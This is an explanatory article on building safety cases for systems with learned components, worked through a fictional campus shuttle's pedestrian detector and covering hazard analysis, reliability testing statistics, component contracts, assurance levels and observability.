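# Designing AI systems that can support a safety case: observability, controllability and the prevention of faults

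## What a safety case is and why architecture matters to it

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose in a particular environment. This is in essence the definition in a UK defence standard, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites as the usual one. Companies write safety cases for reactors, railways, aircraft and, increasingly, systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), to convince a regulator, an independent assessor or their own management that the system may go into service. Because each case covers only a given use and environment, a safety case for a vehicle on a private campus does not support using the same vehicle on a public road.

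The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil production followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident. In each industry, the regulator moved from checking compliance with prescribed rules to setting a goal, and the company had to show how its own design met it.

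This arrangement suits a technology that has few detailed rules. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes that mature standards for safety-related control equipment did not cover AI and that some forbade it. A draft specification of application examples, under the same title, was still at the committee stage in April 2026. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) offers principles for a project-specific argument, on the grounds that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements.

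The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed that preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. Having a safety case therefore does little to prove that a system is safe, and a reader has to judge the argument inside it.

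### Claim, argument and evidence

Consider a passenger shuttle that drives a fixed loop on a campus at up to 15 km/h. Cameras film the path ahead, and a machine-learning model, the detector, searches the images for pedestrians. With invented figures, a miniature safety case for it takes four lines:

- Claim: on the campus loop, the risk that the shuttle hits a pedestrian is acceptably low.
- Argument: the shuttle avoids a pedestrian if the detector reports the person at least 12 metres ahead and the brakes then stop the vehicle within 6 metres.
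- Evidence: in 3,000 staged crossings, the detector reported the person in time in all but two.
- Evidence: in 200 braking tests on wet and dry asphalt, the shuttle always stopped within 6 metres.

The second line is the easiest for developers to leave out, but without it the last two are only test reports. Once the argument is on paper, a reviewer can challenge it by asking what happens if someone steps out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead, whether the staged crossings included children or rain, and what happened in the two that went wrong. In a real safety case, developers answer such questions by splitting the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence.

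Engineers often draw this hierarchy in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines six main symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is the notation's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Context, such as a description of the campus loop, has its own symbol, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, while hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, because a claim would then support itself.

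In this notation, the shuttle's main claim goes in a rectangle at the top, with the campus loop attached as context. A parallelogram below it contains the reasoning about detection and braking. Two smaller rectangles contain the claims that detection works and that braking works, and a circle under each refers to the tests. A hollow diamond under a rectangle marks a claim that the writer has not yet developed. Ovals mark assumptions, which are by definition stated without support, so reviewers do well to read them first. The standard states explicitly that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true.

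### From fault to harm

A safety case has to explain how harm could come about. Engineers use the term "hazard" for a condition of the system that can lead to harm. For the shuttle, one hazard is that it keeps moving towards a person who is within its stopping distance. AAIP's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, from a York research programme on autonomous systems, add that a hazard can develop into an accident through a sequence of normal events. For example, if the person keeps walking, the shuttle can hit them without anything else failing.

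A hazard often starts with a fault, which is a defect in a component or its design. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes the chain of events that most of the field uses. A fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an error, which is an incorrect internal state. If the error reaches the component's output, the component fails, meaning that it stops doing what the rest of the system requires. This failure is a fault for the components that depend on it, and the chain repeats one level up.

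Suppose the shuttle's training images contained almost nobody crouching. That gap leaves a fault in the detector, which stays dormant as long as everyone on the loop stands upright. One evening a student crouches to tie a shoelace, with the low sun behind her. The detector computes an internal score for "person" that is too low (the error) and reports a clear path (the failure). The brake controller works perfectly, but it receives a false report and does not brake. The shuttle as a whole has failed, and the hazard is present. The chain can also stop early. If the detector had found the student in the next image, a tenth of a second later, the error would have disappeared without consequence. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure.

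Standards differ in how they use "error" and "fault". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows one in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. A more serious problem is that some accidents involve no broken component. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites disasters in which components that met their requirements interacted in unforeseen ways, and counts the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the accidents to which such interactions contributed. The analysis therefore starts from hazards and works back to components.

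### Random failures and systematic ones

Engineers distinguish between random and systematic failures. A random failure, such as a camera losing its picture because a cable has corroded, has a physical cause. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but engineers can estimate how often it does from records of thousands of similar cables. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacture, operating procedures or documentation, and only a change there removes it. All software failures are systematic, because a program does not wear out and goes wrong in the same way whenever it receives the same input in the same state.

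The faults of a trained model are also systematic. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a NASA study of an aircraft braking system, explains that this is because a model that no longer learns in service is a fixed function. If it misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time, and so will every copy of it in every vehicle. The chip that runs the model can still fail at random, like any other hardware. A second camera protects against a corroded cable, but a second copy of the detector that receives the same image doesn't protect against misreading it.

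How, then, can anyone quote a failure probability for a model? Pai's answer is that the randomness comes from the world. Let *p(x)* be the probability that input *x* turns up in service, and let *e(x)* be 1 if the model's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability of failure is then the sum over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ *e(x)* · *p(x)*

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses every person who crouches against a low sun, and nobody else. Call each occasion on which the detector has to act a demand. If such people make up one in 1,500 demands on the campus loop, the detector's probability of failure per demand is one in 1,500. If the university then extends the loop past a nursery, where small children often crouch, and the share rises to one in 150, the detector becomes ten times as likely to fail, even though its parameters haven't changed. A model's failure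 probability is therefore meaningful only for a given operating domain, the conditions for which the system is designed.

Khlaaf is much more sceptical of such numbers. She argues that hardware reliability methods assume random failures of parts with known failure rates, and that they do not uncover the design flaws that cause systematic failures. She also describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic, which does not fit the fixed model that Pai analyses. Her main objection still holds, because the formula gives the frequency of failures for a known distribution of inputs but does not show which inputs cause them or why.

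### What is different about a learned component

Conventional software also contains systematic faults, yet aircraft rely on it. Engineers trust it because they can trace the reasons for the code, so someone can explain why any line of a braking program is there. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process, engineers write down what the system must achieve, derive a specification from that, and check the code against the specification. They also check that any code the system doesn't need, such as the unused parts of a library, does no harm.

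With a pedestrian detector, this chain breaks at the first link, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, with every coat, pushchair, umbrella and angle of light. Developers instead collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions of parameters until the model's responses match the labels. The examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete. ISO/IEC lists the absence of a prior specification among the basic obstacles to verifying such models, and warns that more data can make matters worse if it reinforces common cases at the expense of rare, critical ones. The finished parameters don't provide a line-by-line explanation of why the model works. A detector can run exactly as its developers built it and still be inadequate for the job, which ISO calls a "functional insufficiency" and treats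 separately from a malfunction.

Testing alone is enough only where the safety target is modest. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. A critical aircraft function may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, so demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Developers of conventional software can justify more confidence from the same amount of testing because they know the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if someone is already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure let them expect about 10*n* more. They consider that prior confidence unattainable for machine learning at present because its inner workings are too opaque.

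The shuttle is slow, and its target is less strict than an airliner's, but a valid test still needs cases drawn at random from real operation, with a correct verdict on each. The 3,000 staged crossings are not a random sample, because whoever staged them chose who crossed, when and in what weather.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Developers can respond to this in two ways. They can try to make the model itself trustworthy through better data, training, analysis and testing, or they can accept that the model will err and build the rest of the system so that its errors do no harm. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), two researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, contrast these approaches in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* and think that research concentrates too heavily on the first.

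Their main example is a car that uses AI for adaptive cruise control because it gives a smoother ride than simpler methods. If a separate collision-avoidance function, built from radar or laser sensors and simple rules, will brake regardless of what the AI does, then a mistake by the AI only makes the ride less comfortable or perhaps causes an unnecessary stop. The AI's mistakes then affect reliability rather than safety, and reliability requires much less rigorous proof. Nuclear plants have long used this principle, with an independent trip system that shuts the reactor down whatever the control system is doing.

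Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the distinction further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They would treat every AI component as an untrusted black box under external checks, and they call aligning opaque models with human intentions intractable. They give little support for that last claim in their two-page position paper. Khlaaf similarly argues that conformity with intent cannot be the measure of safety, because a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still hurt people.

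The weak point of safe use is perception. An external check has to detect the danger, and if only machine learning can do that, the check has the same difficulty it was meant to remove. How much the check must be able to distinguish depends on the setting. A campus shuttle at 15 km/h can safely stop for any solid object, so a laser scanner that cannot tell a child from a cardboard box may be good enough. On a motorway, braking hard for a box is itself dangerous, so the check has to tell the two apart. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such checks may need AI of their own, preferably of a different design from the AI they guard. Whether outside checks can be enough for language models is disputed. In practice, developers combine safe use with safe AI, and Winther and Fredriksen themselves count safe AI as one part of safe use. A developer has to decide how far the safety case will rely on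 the model's own good behaviour, which depends on the system and setting around the model.

### What the architecture has to do

A system's architecture is its division into components and the rules for how they connect and behave, including when one fails. Bloomfield and Rushby want an architecture in which safety depends on a few critical components, kept as simple as possible, and on barriers that stop a fault in one component from spreading to others. They describe a system as being in one of four states: working correctly, in error, failed safely or failed unsafely. Rigorous development keeps the system working correctly. Fault tolerance corrects errors before they cause a failure, and failure management makes the remaining failures more likely to be safe ones, such as a train coming to a halt.

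A learned component will make errors however carefully it is developed, so more of the safety case depends on recovering from errors and failing safely. Recovery is possible only if the error is detected and a person or device can act on it. The architecture therefore has to let people and other components monitor what each component is doing, and give an authorised person or device a way to intervene. It also has to keep faults few and contained, so that they don't overwhelm the parts that monitor and intervene, and a single defect doesn't disable those parts along with the component they protect against.

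Suppose the shuttle's detector sends the brake controller only "clear" or "not clear", and no other component can apply the brakes if the detector is wrong. After a near miss, nobody can tell whether the lens was dirty or the model was wrong. The safety case for that shuttle has to rest on the claim that the detector almost never errs, which is the hardest claim to support. If another device can see the obstacle and command the brakes, the safety case can rest on a weaker claim about the detector and a stronger one about the other, simpler device. The designers have to make that choice early, because later testing can't add a connection that the vehicle lacks.

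*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that ties such design decisions to the safety argument as developers make them. The University of York first issued the guidance in 2022 and published version 1.1 in July 2026. The process has eight stages, which run alongside ordinary systems engineering. Developers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, write a concept of safe operation, and derive safety requirements from it. They then justify the design, manage its hazardous failures, deal with operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. Each stage ends with a reusable argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, which developers fill in for their own system. At every level of the design, they must show evidence that a requirement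 holds, pass it down to the level below, or do both.

SACE covers only work before deployment, on a single autonomous system, down to the level of its subsystems. For the learned components, it refers developers to AMLAS, a companion guide to the assurance of machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". For the shuttle, the university and its regulator must therefore decide how much risk to pedestrians they will accept before the engineers can complete the first claim in the argument.

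## From hazards to requirements on each component

Suppose the university and its regulator agree that the shuttle may fail to stop for a pedestrian at most once in a million operating hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that someone steps into its path once every 10 hours on average. The shuttle then faces 100,000 demands to stop in a million hours and may fail on one of them, so its failure budget is 10⁻⁵ per demand. These figures are fictitious, like the others in this example. A real operator would have to count how often people step out, because a demand every hour would reduce the budget to 10⁻⁶ per demand at the same tolerable rate.

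Someone has to convert the budget for the whole vehicle into requirements on each part, so that the engineer who chooses the camera or trains the detector knows what to achieve. Critical systems have a poor record at this step. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) trace all accidents to modern aircraft to failures in requirements validation, the check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and none to a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

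### The operating domain and its hazardous scenarios

Hawkins and colleagues' process starts with the operating domain. For the shuttle, this might be the campus loop at up to 15 km/h, in daylight and on lit evenings, in rain but not in snow, with the people, bicycles and parked vans along the route. A domain that lists only "people" omits differences between children and adults that affect safety, so Hawkins and colleagues would list them separately for a shuttle like this. Too much detail, however, soon makes the number of combinations to analyse unmanageable. The domain should also include encounters unrelated to the shuttle's task, such as a dog on the path.

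Engineers then write down operating scenarios, such as driving past the library as a lecture ends, and break each one into steps. At some steps the shuttle has to establish a fact, such as whether anyone is in the path, and at others it has to choose an action. For each choice, the engineers combine the true situation, the detector's report and the possible actions:

| Person in path? | Detector reports a person? | Shuttle's action | Outcome |
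|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brakes | Standing passengers may fall |
| No | No | Keeps its speed | Safe |

The shuttle can hit a pedestrian because the detector missed them or because a correct report never reached the brakes. Hawkins and colleagues would treat both as one hazardous scenario, in which the shuttle is following the loop and keeps its speed with a person in its path. They leave the detector's report out of the definition because a wrong report is only one possible cause, and the requirement has to hold whatever the cause. An unnecessary stop is also hazardous, though less severe, so the designers can't just make the shuttle brake at every shadow.

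Nobody can list every scenario on an open campus. Engineers can make the list more complete by asking people with different experience to review it, simulating the scenarios, and comparing them with recordings from the real route.

### Defining safe operation

The next step is to state how the shuttle must behave to keep these scenarios acceptably safe. Hawkins and colleagues call the result a safe operating concept, and they word its requirements in terms of the vehicle's visible behaviour, without naming any component. For example, "when a person is in the path at least 12 metres ahead, the shuttle shall stop at least 1 metre short of that person." The designers can meet this requirement with cameras, lasers or a lower speed.

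At 15 km/h, the shuttle covers about 4.2 metres per second and needs 6 metres to stop once it brakes. With 1 metre of clearance, 5 metres remain, which gives the shuttle 1.2 seconds to detect the person and begin braking. Someone who steps out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead is therefore too close. At 6 km/h, the shuttle travels 2 metres in 1.2 seconds and, braking equally hard, stops after about 1 metre more. This leads to another requirement: "While passing a parked vehicle, the shuttle shall not exceed 6 km/h." A better detector could not replace this requirement, because the van hides the person until they step out.

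A safe operating concept can also include a reduced operating domain, which sets tighter limits under particular conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed. It may carry its passengers to a safe place, but only at a speed low enough for its short-range sensors.

### Passing requirements down without losing their intent

Designers then divide the shuttle into sensing, control and braking, divide each of these into components, and split the requirements at every level. The 1.2 seconds might become 0.1 seconds for the camera and image preparation, 0.5 for the detector and 0.2 for the brake controller, with 0.4 in reserve. They split the failure budget too. If the brakes may fail on 10⁻⁶ of demands, 9 × 10⁻⁶ remains for failures to notice the person. The list of requirements grows at each level because each design decision raises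 new questions. If no camera on the market can meet its requirements, the designers must change the design and split the requirements again.

A component requirement can fail to serve the higher-level requirement it was derived from, even if the derivation is correctly recorded. Suppose the detector is required to "detect the pedestrian in 99.9% of test images", and its developers test it with 1,000 people who each appear in 20 successive images. A detector that misses 20 different people in one image each scores 99.9%, and so does one that misses a single person in all 20 images. The first does no harm because it finds each person a tenth of a second later, but with the second, the shuttle would have hit someone. The requirement should instead count the people whom the detector fails to report in time, because the higher-level requirement depends on timely reports. Hawkins and colleagues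 therefore ask developers to explain why the lower-level requirements are sufficient, not just to record which requirement each came from.

Requirements also depend on assumptions about hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers had formalised 20 requirements for the arm, including some on the choice of grasping point and the force applied. Experiments on a physical test rig showed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

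### Why testing the whole shuttle is not enough

If the operator could simply test the finished vehicle against its budget, much of this work would be unnecessary. For an airliner, the 115,000 years of testing behind a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour rule this out. That figure comes from a short piece of probability theory. Suppose someone starts by regarding every possible failure probability as equally likely, and then sees *k* demands without a failure. The probability that the next *m* demands will also pass without a failure is

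(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *k*, this is almost exactly one half, and the same holds for hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing 1,000 copies of the system at once would still take more than a century.

The shuttle's target is less strict, and test planners usually work with a confidence level instead. If the true probability of failure on each demand is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit, the testers need enough failure-free demands that a shuttle exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. That number is about 3 divided by the limit.

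The testers need about 300,000 demands without a failure for a target of 10⁻⁵. At one demand every 10 hours, that would take one shuttle 3 million hours, or about 340 years of running day and night. They need only about 3,000 demands for a target of 10⁻³. If they staged 100 crossings a day, 3,000 would take a month and 300,000 would take more than eight years.

Any failure raises the number of demands needed to support a claim. The detector missed two people in the 3,000 staged crossings described earlier. Even if those crossings had been a random sample of real use, they would support a limit of only about 2 × 10⁻³ on the probability of failure per demand. With two failures, supporting a limit of 10⁻³ takes about 6,300 demands.

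A limit of 10⁻³ is therefore a realistic aim for testing one channel, meaning a complete chain from a sensor to a brake command. A detector that fails only when a person is crouching against a low sun, which happens in one demand in 1,500, would meet that limit but exceed the shuttle's overall budget almost 70-fold. The remaining factor of 100 between the limit and the budget has to come from the architecture, such as a second channel, whose benefit depends on how often the two channels fail together.

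### Combining tests with confidence in the design

The same test results are stronger evidence when the assessor knows the system's design. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much stronger, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure probability before testing. Few assessors can justify one, and when the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on it. The conservative method requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴". Of all the distributions consistent with that belief, it uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

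Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most *ε*, and let *p* be the weaker limit that the assessor wants to claim. After *n* demands without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ *θ* / [(1 − *ε*)ⁿ *θ* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ (1 − *θ*)]

In this case, the tests are least able to distinguish a good system from a bad one, because the good system only just meets *ε* and the bad one is only slightly worse than *p*.

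With 90% prior confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻⁴, the formula requires about 830 failure-free demands, instead of 3,000, to support a claim of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. With only 10% prior confidence, it requires about 5,700. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. A standard analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Strong prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the distance to 69 million miles, and weak confidence raises it to 476 million.

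No amount of testing can support a claim below *ε*. To claim 10⁻⁵ for the whole shuttle, an assessor would need prior confidence in a lower figure. Even with 90% prior confidence in 10⁻⁶, the formula requires about 83,000 failure-free demands, or 830,000 hours. The method reduces the testing each channel needs, but the shuttle still needs more than one channel.

Zhao and colleagues seek prior confidence mainly in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Engineers might reach 90% confidence in a laser scanner with a short program this way. They probably won't for the detector, because Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to opaque models applies to it in full. A good record with an earlier model is weak support, because *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes in architecture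 or function can shift behaviour significantly. The savings therefore go to the components that were already easier to assure.

The formula also assumes that demands are independent and that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Twenty images of one student don't count as 20 independent demands, and ten crossings in the same fog provide less evidence than ten on different days. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate the worst case for an assessor who has some doubt about independence. Confidence at first rises with the number of failure-free results but eventually falls, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. They also show that a calculation meant to be conservative can be too optimistic if the records don't distinguish missed dangers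 from false alarms. In one of their examples, recovering confidence after a single failure takes about 1,000 times as many further successes as it does under the cruder calculation.

After repairing a fault, testers may want to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on record and assume the repair changed nothing. Evidence gathered under different conditions can count in part. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven through a winter and is about to operate in summer. In their numerical example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace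 about 120 summer ones.

An operator can also begin with a smaller claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping: the first year's claim covers only the few vehicles in service, and each successful year supports the next, larger claim. Given strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could support the first 100,000 hours of service. They concede that the estimated risk is higher for the earliest users and that the procedure is sound only when it starts from confidence in the design.

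### Component boundaries and contracts

To keep the critical components few and simple, designers have to decide which functions belong in each one. On the shuttle, the program that triggers emergency braking should not also plan the route or run the passenger display. Each extra function can introduce faults and makes existing ones harder to find. Some functions that look minor still need care. Bloomfield and Rushby note, for example, that event logging may be critical because investigators depend on it after a failure.

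A fault can spread between components that a design diagram shows as unconnected. If the detector and the brake controller share a processor, a detector stuck in a loop can use up the time the controller needs or overwrite the controller's memory. Partitioning prevents this by reserving memory and processor time for each program. Separate processors give stronger protection, although the failure of a shared power supply can still disable both. Bloomfield and Rushby count such mechanisms among the hardest engineering problems in computer science and advise designers to use well-proven products instead of writing their own.

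Designers can record what each component needs and provides in a contract. The detector's contract might look like this:

- Assumptions: each image is less than 0.1 seconds old, the lens is clean, the light is above a stated level, and the shuttle travels at no more than 15 km/h.
- Guarantee: within 0.5 seconds, the detector reports any person in the path at least 12 metres ahead, whether standing, sitting or crouching, and fails to do so on no more than one demand in 1,000.

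Each assumption must match either another component's guarantee or a fact about the operating domain. The speed limiter guarantees the speed, and the camera's contract covers the age of the image. But no component guarantees a clean lens, so the designers have found a gap before building anything. They can add a dirt sensor, prescribe cleaning before each trip, or require the detector to tolerate some dirt. If they do none of these, the figure of one in 1,000 applies only while the lens is clean, and it will sometimes get dirty in use.

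### Whether pre-processing and post-processing belong to the learned component

Conventional software corrects each image's lens distortion, crops it and adjusts its brightness before the model receives it. After the model runs, other conventional software discards uncertain detections, merges duplicates and estimates distances. The designers have to decide whether this code is part of the learned component. The decision matters most when a monitor, a separate component that checks the model during operation, uses the same images. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines the problem for aircraft.

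If the image-preparation code lies inside the learned component's boundary, it needs only the rigour that applies to the detector, which keeps development cheap. The monitor then can't safely use the prepared images, because a cropping fault that cuts off the left edge would hide a pedestrian there from both the detector and the monitor. The monitor needs raw images and its own preparation software, which adds cost and can cause mismatches between the two. If the designers give it the prepared images anyway, they must either raise the whole learned component to the monitor's standard or accept a monitor that is no more trustworthy than the detector.

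If only the model is inside the boundary, the monitor may use the shared code, but the developers then have to write and check that code to the monitor's higher standard. For a large image-processing library, this could take more work than building the monitor. A fault in the shared code can also still affect both components.

Fenn and colleagues also consider splitting the pre-processing. A small input-assurance function outside the boundary performs the operations that need high assurance, while routine work such as normalising the data stays inside. This looks like the best choice for the shuttle, because a program that checks whether an image is complete and recent can be short, and the detector's contract already requires that check.

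The test figure of one failure in 1,000 has to cover the entire chain, wherever the boundary lies. For example, post-processing discards detections that score below a threshold, and raising that threshold can make the system miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have detected, even if the model is unchanged.

### Assurance levels

Developers also need to know how much rigour each component requires. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (for software, also called design assurance levels), which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. The level determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test, because these activities are the defence against systematic faults. Targets for failure rates are separate, although Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate levels C and D with rates of about 10⁻⁶ and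 10⁻³. Cars have a comparable scale, the automotive safety integrity levels. Salako and Muhammad explain that these depend on the severity of a hazardous event, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it.

A component that performs a critical function alone must meet the function's full assurance level. Fenn and colleagues note that there is no accepted method for showing that a learned component meets a high level. The architecture can lower the level the component needs. Aviation practice allows a complex function to be at level C if a simple monitor at level A can disconnect it. A level A backup can justify a similar reduction.

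For a learned function, Fenn and colleagues attach three conditions to such an arrangement. The function must still reach level C, the monitor must detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and none of the function's failures may disable the monitor. They think partitioning could in principle satisfy the third condition, but they doubt whether developers can meet the first two. Developers therefore still need an accepted way to show that a neural network meets even the lower level, C.

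Designers may also take credit for protective measures only once. If the shuttle's designers have already lowered the level of the whole driving system because an attendant on board can press an emergency stop, they may not lower the detector's level again because of a laser scanner. Otherwise, each team could assume that another team's component provides the protection, and no component would have to meet the original level.

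### Modular and end-to-end driving systems

All of this assumes that a driving system has separate components. Many developers now train one model to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, an approach called end-to-end design. Fenn and colleagues class such a model, used alone, as a single channel that inherits every safety requirement. For the shuttle, the model would have to meet the full 10⁻⁵ requirement by itself.

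Developers have reasons for accepting this. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the company's earlier modular design was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". The British company Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. At the CES trade show in 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia said that separating perception from planning can limit a system in unusual situations, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The objection to modules has some force, because an interface that carries only positions and speeds leaves out cues that human drivers use, such as a person's glance over the shoulder before crossing.

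Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, takes the opposite view in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He says relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate and a moving vehicle can't reload and try again. All these people describe their own companies' products, so their statements are better evidence of what the companies build than of which design is safer.

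The products differ less than the arguments. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that Waymo trains as a whole and whose parts exchange learned numerical representations. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, so Waymo can check its behaviour while it is driving. Nvidia criticises the separation of perception from planning, but its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with the end-to-end model that does the core driving.

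For a safety case, how the developers trained the parts matters less than whether the running system has an interface where an independent component can check and override it. An explicit list of objects can serve as this interface, but if the planning part also receives the learned representations, it may act on information that is not in the list, and a check of the list will miss errors in that information. A separate channel with its own sensor and connection to the brakes avoids this problem. On the campus loop, where the shuttle can safely stop for any solid object, this channel can be simple, and the designers can keep it whether the main driving system is modular or end-to-end.

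## Making the state of each component observable

The contract for the shuttle's detector holds only under stated conditions, such as a clean lens. When a condition fails, the failure may not be visible from outside, because the detector can report "clear" both when the path is empty and when the lens is dirty. Observability is the degree to which someone can determine a component's state, including its faults, from what the component exposes. The term comes from control theory, which also explains why some faults stay hidden no matter how long anyone watches.

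### Observability in control theory

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept of observability around 1960 for linear dynamic systems. The state of such a system is a list of *n* numbers, *x*, which changes over time according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the known input. An observer sees only the outputs, *y* = *Cx*. The system is observable if the inputs and outputs over some period determine the state. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call a state unobservable if a system that starts from it produces, for every input, the same output as one that starts from zero.

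To test whether a system is observable, engineers stack the matrices *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ and count the linearly independent rows. The system is observable if this number, the rank, equals *n*. The stacked matrix contains *A* and *C* but not *B*, so the way the input acts on the system does not affect the result (University of Illinois lecture slides).

Suppose the shuttle measures its distance to a parked van with a sensor that has an unknown bias. Let *x*₁ be the true distance and *x*₂ the bias, so that the sensor reads *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *C* is the row (1 1). The bias is constant, and the distance changes only with the shuttle's speed, which is a known input, so *A* is zero. The stacked matrix has the rows (1 1) and (0 0), so its rank is 1, but there are two unknowns. A reading of 14 metres could mean 14 metres and no bias, or 12 metres and a bias of 2, and driving closer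 reduces the distance equally in both cases, so the readings would be the same.

A second, unbiased sensor adds the row (1 0) to *C* and raises the rank to 2. If it reads 12 metres, the first sensor's bias must be 2 metres. But if the second sensor also has an unknown bias, there are three unknowns and the rank is still 2. If the readings then differ, at least one sensor must be wrong, but we can't tell which.

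For a large neural network, this test is only an analogy. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2*, shows that full rank determines the state everywhere in a linear system, but only near the point where the engineer calculated the rank in a nonlinear one. The test also requires known equations for how the state changes. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues and their roots* (2025) extends the theory to some neural networks but keeps that assumption. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the definitions to language models, treating the window of recent text as the state. A reader can reconstruct the present state once the model has produced enough output to fill the window, but cannot always recover the starting state, because some models produce the same output from every starting state.

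The pedestrian detector differs in a more basic way. Developers can copy all of its internal values, called activations, from memory, but they can't tell from these alone whether a report is correct, because that depends on who is standing on the path. Designers can still use the reasoning behind the test. For each fault, they can ask whether a harmless condition would produce the same signals and, if so, add a measurement that distinguishes the two.

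### Observability in software testing

Software testers use "observability" more loosely, to mean how easily they can see what a program is doing inside. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) comes close to this meaning. It recommends that designers define states that matter to the system's purpose and last long enough to test. Qualified people should be able to observe each state through means such as logs, debuggers and breakpoints, and to put the system into that state through defined operations. A breakpoint halts the program at a chosen line, so it is useful on a test bench but not in a moving vehicle.

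While the system is in service, a person or device can request values from it, receive signals it sends, or watch its physical behaviour. Watching is the slowest method. By the time an attendant notices that the shuttle isn't slowing down, much of the 1.2 seconds available for detecting a person and starting to brake has passed.

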